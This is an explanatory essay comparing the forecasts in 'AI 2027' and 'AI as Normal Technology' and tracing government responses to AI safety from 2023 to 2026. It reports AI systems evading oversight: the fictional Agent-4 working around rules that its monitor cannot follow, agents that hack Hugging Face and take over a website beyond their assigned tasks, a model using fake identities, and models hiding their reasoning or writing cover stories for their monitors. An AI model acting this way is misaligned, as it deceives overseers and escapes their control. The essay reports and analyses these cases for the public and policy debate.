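In April 2025 two small teams published opposing accounts of AI's future, and both reached a much larger audience than they expected. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan had also co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, call the essay "extremely influential".

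AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology both predict that AI will matter a great deal. They disagree about how quickly a new capability changes the world outside the laboratory, and about whether people could keep control of very capable systems. These disagreements lead them to recommend different research.

### From automated coding to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. They measure this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

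| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI handles routine coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of that researcher at work | 50 |
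| December 2027 | Superintelligence, much better than the best person at every cognitive task | |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March, but its research goes only four times as fast because experiments still need computing power and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. This research multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

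The danger comes from OpenBrain's training, which rewards results that look good. Its researchers can check for honesty only on problems with clear answers. By September the newest model, Agent-4, pursues success at its tasks and treats the company's rules as a constraint to work around. OpenBrain relies on the previous model to watch it, but that model can't follow Agent-4's reasoning, which is no longer in English. China has stolen an earlier model, so neither OpenBrain nor the White House wants to slow down. AI 2027 has one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows.

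If events go this way, alignment research has to produce results by about the autumn of 2027, because after that people can't check what the AI researchers are doing. A mathematical theory that takes fifteen years to develop would come too late. To be useful, a project would have to apply to systems much like today's. Examples include examining a model's internal workings, putting it in situations that tempt it to misbehave, and keeping its written reasoning readable. Companies would need security good enough to stop foreign spies, and governments would need to know about models that companies have built but not released. A three-year study of how hospitals use a 2025 model would be worth much less, since it would end after superintelligence had arrived.

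In July 2026 the team published a policy to go with the forecast, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade on alignment. The title refers to the year superintelligence would arrive if governments followed the plan, and the team expects it much sooner if they don't. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare.

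### From slow adoption to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that *AI 2027* depicts as happening in quick succession: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Different factors limit the speed of each process, and the last is usually the slowest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

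Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals have good reason to be slow to trust such a tool, and they would still need to test a more powerful model on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their argument about economic change holds even if AI research speeds up without limit.

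Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capable AI would escape control. They argue that an organisation normally gives a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This safeguard might fail if a system behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Kokotajlo and colleagues fear that detection will fail as AI surpasses its overseers. The two teams disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it exists, and they would still disagree if both expected Agent-4 in 2060.

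Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. Being speculative in this sense is a reason to study a risk, whereas sceptics in 2015 often used the word to mean that serious researchers need not bother.

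Narayanan and Kapoor's own research priorities are less about the model itself than about how criminals actually use AI, whether professionals work better with it, and what goes wrong after release. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no reliable information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters and secure browsers work better, and they also stop phishing that people write themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call this general approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them.

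"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, or limiting the number of people who can get powerful AI. It argues that this would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed once a model leaked. It also objects on the moral ground that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who shared the paper's forecast but not that principle might still accept licences for the largest models as a precaution with little downside.

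The argument from slow adoption also has a narrower scope than readers often assume. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs had been gradual but thought its risks called for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan stressed in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that they had made two separate arguments. Their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but the one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait long either, and *AI 2027* needs rapid adoption in only that one industry to get started.

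### What the two teams agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and did not find one. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

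The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams used "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, while working faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

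They also agreed on a good deal of research and policy. They thought that alignment was unsolved and that researchers should work on it, but that nobody should rely on it as the last defence. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits, and governments to hire people who understand AI. Most of these measures are useful on either timeline, which is probably why they were easy to agree on.

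Despite the friendly tone, the remaining disagreements were large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, at the speed the real world allows. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade. The team also expects other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but not essential. AI Futures Project's earlier *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, had already called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

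### How each side's standing came to depend on dates

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to judge them by their record. They introduced Kokotajlo as someone whose earlier predictions had held up well and Lifland as the top forecaster on a RAND leaderboard. They also hoped that concrete predictions would let people see years later who was right. This gave them a kind of credibility that Bostrom lacked in 2014, when he declined to be confident about any date. But many readers reduced their dozens of predictions to the year in the title.

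The year 2027 came from an early draft. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The best-known technical criticism of AI 2027 came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One of the team's methods extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On one of the curves the team used, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, and an infinite number of doublings takes only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length within 40 months, however short the tasks are at the start. Titotal objected that the team had given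 little evidence for such a curve, and that a forecast should depend more on what AI can already do.

The criticism was largely right. The team later found and corrected a mistake in how it had generated a published graph of the curve. In August 2026 it also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. The criticism weakens the case for 2027 more than it weakens the rest of the scenario, because the events after the superhuman coder could follow the same course if it arrived in 2032.

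The team's forecasts have since moved in both directions, and they concern several different milestones:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025 (scenario) | Superintelligence | December 2027 |
| April 2025 (median) | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 |
| April 2025 (medians) | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
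| July 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 1.5 years later than before |
| November 2025 (medians) | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Kokotajlo expects it in 2027 |

The automated coder milestone is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder milestone. A company reaches it when it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The August figures also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

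The scenario's March 2027 was its date for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's 2035 was his median for strong AGI, which had moved back four years. Comparing the two dates could wrongly suggest that the team had moved its forecast back eight years. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published a post meant to correct "common misunderstandings" of this kind. The project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By late November, according to Patel, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, the same year as in the original scenario.

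The August update included a simple method that shows how uncertain these dates are. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo thought that the speedup was 2x, that its excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the date is about May 2028. But nobody knows the starting speedup well. Anthropic's employees put it at 4x in a survey, which would give September 2027. The evaluation group METR measured up to 1.2x, which would give May 2029, although METR thought its figure was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

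The team also graded its scenario, judging in February 2026 that the world had moved about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and in August that it had moved 70% to 90% as fast. The team had correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automated coding. It had been wrong that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, and wrong about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. One critic pointed out that the speed-up in AI research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level early in the year, well below the overall grade.

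Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, which made their forecast harder to score, but people still judged it by events. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some readers decided that the normal-technology view was right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might not have understood the thesis, which was about adoption and did not require models to stop improving.

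Narayanan and Kapoor's title had caused some of the confusion. In the same guide, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been better but would not have signalled an alternative to the belief that AI is exceptional. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell predicted that the phrase would become a slogan for disaffected legal scholars and policy experts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. Watters (2026) rejected the label from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a lecture series critical of AI in education. *AI as Normal Technology* gave people who doubted the superintelligence story a respectable position to cite, much as *AI 2027* did for people who believed it.

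### The survey on scaling

In March 2025, a month before either publication, the AAAI released a report on the future of AI research. In its survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The news site Futurism wrote that the technology industry was pouring billions into a dead end.

As with Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, people used the answer to one question to settle another. The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive by any route, or how dangerous it would be. A respondent could have thought scaling insufficient and still found *AI 2027* plausible, because in that scenario OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder only after automated researchers have found better algorithms, including a new way for models to reason and remember without writing their thoughts down. 70% of respondents opposed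 halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, a policy that people associate with short timelines.

The survey shows that many researchers thought something important was missing in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, because companies have changed their methods as well as their scale. It also doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is about what happens after someone invents a method.

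### What forecasters got right about 2025

A better test is to ask people for forecasts and wait. The organisation AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

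| Question | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
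| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was. The revenue question included an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold over the year and many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

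AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median. The inference is weak because people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the other questions as people who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about when AI will replace workers, as Erdil does.

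Revenue is the result that least fits either team's reputation. People who worried about very rapid AI progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Revenue also measures adoption more directly than test scores do, so the result counts somewhat against slow diffusion. But a company can buy AI for all its employees long before it reorganises their work, and the gains from electricity came mostly from reorganising factories.

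### Capability and adoption in 2026

The evidence on capability shifted strongly towards *AI 2027* during the year. AI systems settled several well-known open problems in mathematics and improved quickly at writing software. Both teams had written in November 2025 that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that expectation proved wrong within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had also thought that there were few real-world tasks outside games at which AI could quickly surpass people, as it had in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of them, perhaps because a computer can check a proof much as it can tell who has won at chess.

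The evidence on adoption shows much less sign of a break. Thompson found in May that American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described people taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but it doesn't distinguish their view well from that of *AI 2027*. In the joint statement, both teams expect gradual adoption until strong AGI, so several more years of ordinary employment figures would not count against either view unless strong AGI had arrived in the meantime.

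The progress in mathematics led Patel to shorten his forecast. He had been one of the best-known people arguing that AI was less useful than it looked. On the Limitless Podcast, he had once given AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

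Patel reasons that AI improves fastest at tasks where it can check its own answers, and that enough of AI research fits this description for AI to improve quickly there too. He also cites evidence from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic, that AI is already speeding up the company's progress. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, an author of *AI 2027*, for helping with much of the research and writing, so his conversion is not fully independent support for that forecast.

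Patel changed his mind about capability more than about adoption. A reader with an office job told him that AI was nowhere near as useful at work as he claimed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he still thought it "totally wrong" to believe a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models don't learn on the job as people do. Someone who expects AI research to be automated before most other work can therefore hold both Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present economy and *AI 2027*'s view of the next few years.

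Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their views, though less. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a large machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He told researchers to take that possibility seriously, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put them all out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, a subject that took up a paragraph of Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay.

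Narayanan and Kapoor's "unless and until" does not protect their view from being proved wrong. They wrote in the joint statement that it will have failed if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, and they had separately acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Timing is a harder problem for their position. If *AI 2027* is roughly right, people would have only months between the first clear sign of a break and the arrival of superintelligence, which is too little time to build institutions or negotiate a treaty. Resilience would help with the misuse of AI in those months, but much less with a system that nobody controls.

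The teams' most important disagreement about evidence is now whether AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. This is good evidence that AI can't yet do a scientist's whole job. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because an AI company needs cheaper and better training runs more than publishable papers, and it can measure whether a training run has improved. STABL plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

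## Governments and the changing standing of AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the British and American governments each founded an institute for AI safety. In 2025 the governments that succeeded them removed "safety" from both institutes' names, and a White House adviser said that the people who feared advanced AI had been wrong. By the autumn of 2026 one of those people was advising the US Senate on how to slow AI companies down. The predicted time until AGI mostly shortened over these years, so forecasts alone cannot explain why official recognition of AI safety rose, fell and rose again.

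### Bletchley and the first institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, governments at the summit committed to testing advanced AI, and companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. The IET, an engineering body, reported that Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week.

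The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April, the month after GPT-4's release and the pause letter. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the taskforce's initial budget as £100 million, more than any other country was spending on AI safety. This budget, about $120 million, was over a third of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in the eight years to 2024. Ministers also promised to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if it could show it still needed the money. The institute had no power over model releases and did not plan to certify any model as safe.

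Its first tests were to cover misuse (such as hacking and weapons), effects on society (such as bias, privacy and discrimination), weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control. The remit as written therefore included concerns of both the safety and the ethics communities.

Ministers gave no date for AGI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and said the institute's mission was to minimise surprise. She also quoted the mathematician I.J. Good, who said it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Eight years earlier, LeCun had used science fiction as his example of what nobody needed to worry about yet. ChatGPT explains this change in attitude better than any forecast does. Ministers had learned from it that AI could catch them unprepared, which is a reason to build expertise whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

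Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that it was a "missed opportunity". The signatories included trade union federations, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They objected to a closed event about "remote" existential risks, at which the companies building the systems would help to shape the rules. They said algorithms were already getting people fired and hurting their chances of getting loans because of their postcodes. Calling existential risks "remote" depends on a forecast, but most of the complaint was about who had been invited.

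The summit included a few of these critics. AI Now's director attended both days and warned government leaders and executives about the power of a handful of companies (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Civil-society participants also signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which asked governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms. Ethics researchers therefore had a few seats and a share of the new institute's remit, but little control over the agenda.

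### Paris and the renaming of the institutes

France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier. On his first day, he ended a Biden administration requirement that AI companies submit their safety tests to the government, which he considered burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

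Later that week Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic intended to help the economy grow. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

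Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included effects on society among the four subjects for testing. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but still supports alignment research, including the work on learning theory described earlier, so the change affected ethics researchers more by removing part of their field from its remit. The AI Now Institute was also unhappy about a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, because security weaknesses in AI models could themselves endanger the country.

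The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (quoted in MeriTalk). CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)).

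"Demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence that loss of control did not obviously meet in 2025. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move away from both long-term risk and public accountability, the main concerns of the two communities. But CAISI kept the voluntary testing of new models begun under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The change of government explains the American turn away from AI safety. In Britain, Labour had already been in office for seven months and had kept the AI Safety Institute's name until the week of Vance's speech, so the wish for investment and good relations with Washington probably mattered more than the election. Forecast timelines had become shorter since Bletchley, which would be expected to make governments more concerned about safety, but both governments moved the other way. A leader who expects extremely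 powerful AI soon may want to build it first, so a short timeline can also be an argument against caution.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI, made the best-known case against the safety community's predictions on 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). The argument has four premises:

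1. The "doomers" predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes superintelligent.
2. In such a take-off, competitors could not keep overtaking one another.
3. Competitors do keep overtaking one another. The leading models get similar scores, and each is developing its own specialities.
4. Models cannot set their own objectives. People have to prompt them and check the results.

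Sacks concluded that the doomers had been wrong, that fears of mass unemployment were overhyped too, and that many competing models would probably balance one another's power.

The first premise fairly represents some people in the safety community, including Bostrom, who had feared that a machine might quickly overtake its makers. But hardly anyone had said this would happen by August 2025, and even *AI 2027* put the first superhuman coder 19 months after that. The second premise reasonably describes a take-off that is well advanced, but it does not rule out one that begins later. Sacks himself wrote that the situation "could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes.

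The third premise was true of the models publicly available in 2025. It supports Sacks's point about monopoly better than his point about danger, because five companies in a close race each have a reason to rush their safety tests. The incidents of 2026 undermined the fourth premise.

A missed early date also has little effect on conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance of arriving later this century, with a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it comes. Her total risk is 8%. If 2027 ends without AGI, she should raise the chance that it arrives later this century to 75% (60 ÷ 80), so her total risk falls only to 7.5%. She may have more time to prepare, but she has learned almost nothing about whether people can control AGI.

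Slow progress could itself make AI less dangerous. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 10%. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure was 2%. Both optimists and pessimists thought that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some of the gap must also reflect the later arrival of stronger AI, since an assistant in 2030 may not become much more capable for decades. Slow progress would therefore give experts good reason to worry less, but a 2% chance of losing at least 800 million people is still an expected loss of at least 16 million lives.

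Sacks did address the risk AGI would pose if it arrived, arguing that a balance of power between models would limit it. That argument would have been just as relevant if he had expected AGI the following year. But AI systems could keep one another in check without leaving people in charge.

He also had a different disaster in mind. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of companies and the state that used AI for censorship and control. The AI ethics community shares his fear of concentrated power, though few of its members would agree with him about who is abusing it. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that his firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI, so financial interest doesn't explain his view in any simple way.

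By November, Sacks was attributing public dislike of AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the journalist Eva Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). This was boundary-work, since it made the safety community's donors the issue, and criticizing them did not require refuting any forecast.

### Mythos and the White House accord

The administration's attitude began to change because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first withheld it from the public. White House staff drafted an executive order that would have had the government review models for up to 90 days before release, but Trump cancelled it, saying the order could hurt American competitiveness. On 2 June 2026 he signed a narrower version. Under it, security agencies would design secret tests of models' hacking ability, and companies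 could choose to give the government access to their models 30 days before release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

A visible event had put government testing back on the agenda, but the industry's allies made it optional. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump, secured the shorter period and the voluntary framework, and pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

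On 12 June the government abruptly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a government restricting a model's release on safety grounds, because the models were already public. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would impose such a restriction by 2030.

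Loss of control became visible over the following months. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI executives knew about this for weeks before the public did. The British institute reported that an Anthropic model had adopted several fake identities. Irwin (2026) found in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were slow to respond, partly because the Senate was on holiday. However, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026).

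Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Cotra had written Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, but the announcement described her as an investigator of the Hugging Face attack.

In September Amodei called for leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump promised never to "stifle" a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. AI that met his description would qualify as transformative AI. Bostrom had been called a scaremonger for making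 this sort of claim, but Trump used it as a reason to develop AI faster. He also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and Trump called the deal "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

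The rogue agents led to the accord, which was probably voluntary because of economic interest. Huang and Sacks were both advising Trump, who wanted to stay ahead of China and keep AI driving economic growth (The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026)). The day before, Reuters had reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought the danger was, but it shows how respectable the idea had become.

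### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The next day Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Andy Kim, its senior Democrat. He gave about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

He spent much more of his five minutes on control than on dates. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, knowing that this was outside their assigned tasks, although they had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. A company with automated research would run groups of agents hundreds of times larger, and its staff would depend on AI to explain what was happening. He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they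 are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done.

Kokotajlo asked for two policies. He wanted AI companies to be much more transparent, and pointed out that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, for six days. He also wanted companies to use less computing power for AI research. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for this research. Cutting that to 10% would raise the share for products, safety work and everything else from about 50% to 90%.

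Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, testified in the U.S. Senate about models that deceive people to pursue their own goals. In Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, he writes that such concerns were confined to thought experiments before large language models. He also reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

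The hearing fits well with the explanation based on standards of evidence. For years, many safety researchers had expected AI to escape control, but Congress gave them little attention. Senators invited them after AI had escaped control on a small scale. The forecast still mattered, because a thousand misbehaving agents are a nuisance if AI stays as it is, but a much more serious warning if AI research is about to be automated.

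A few days after the warnings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized them, saying that alarmism without solutions is not leadership. But he also announced that the United States would propose a system under which it and China would warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

### Unreleased models and proposed limits

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring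 them. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix this, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

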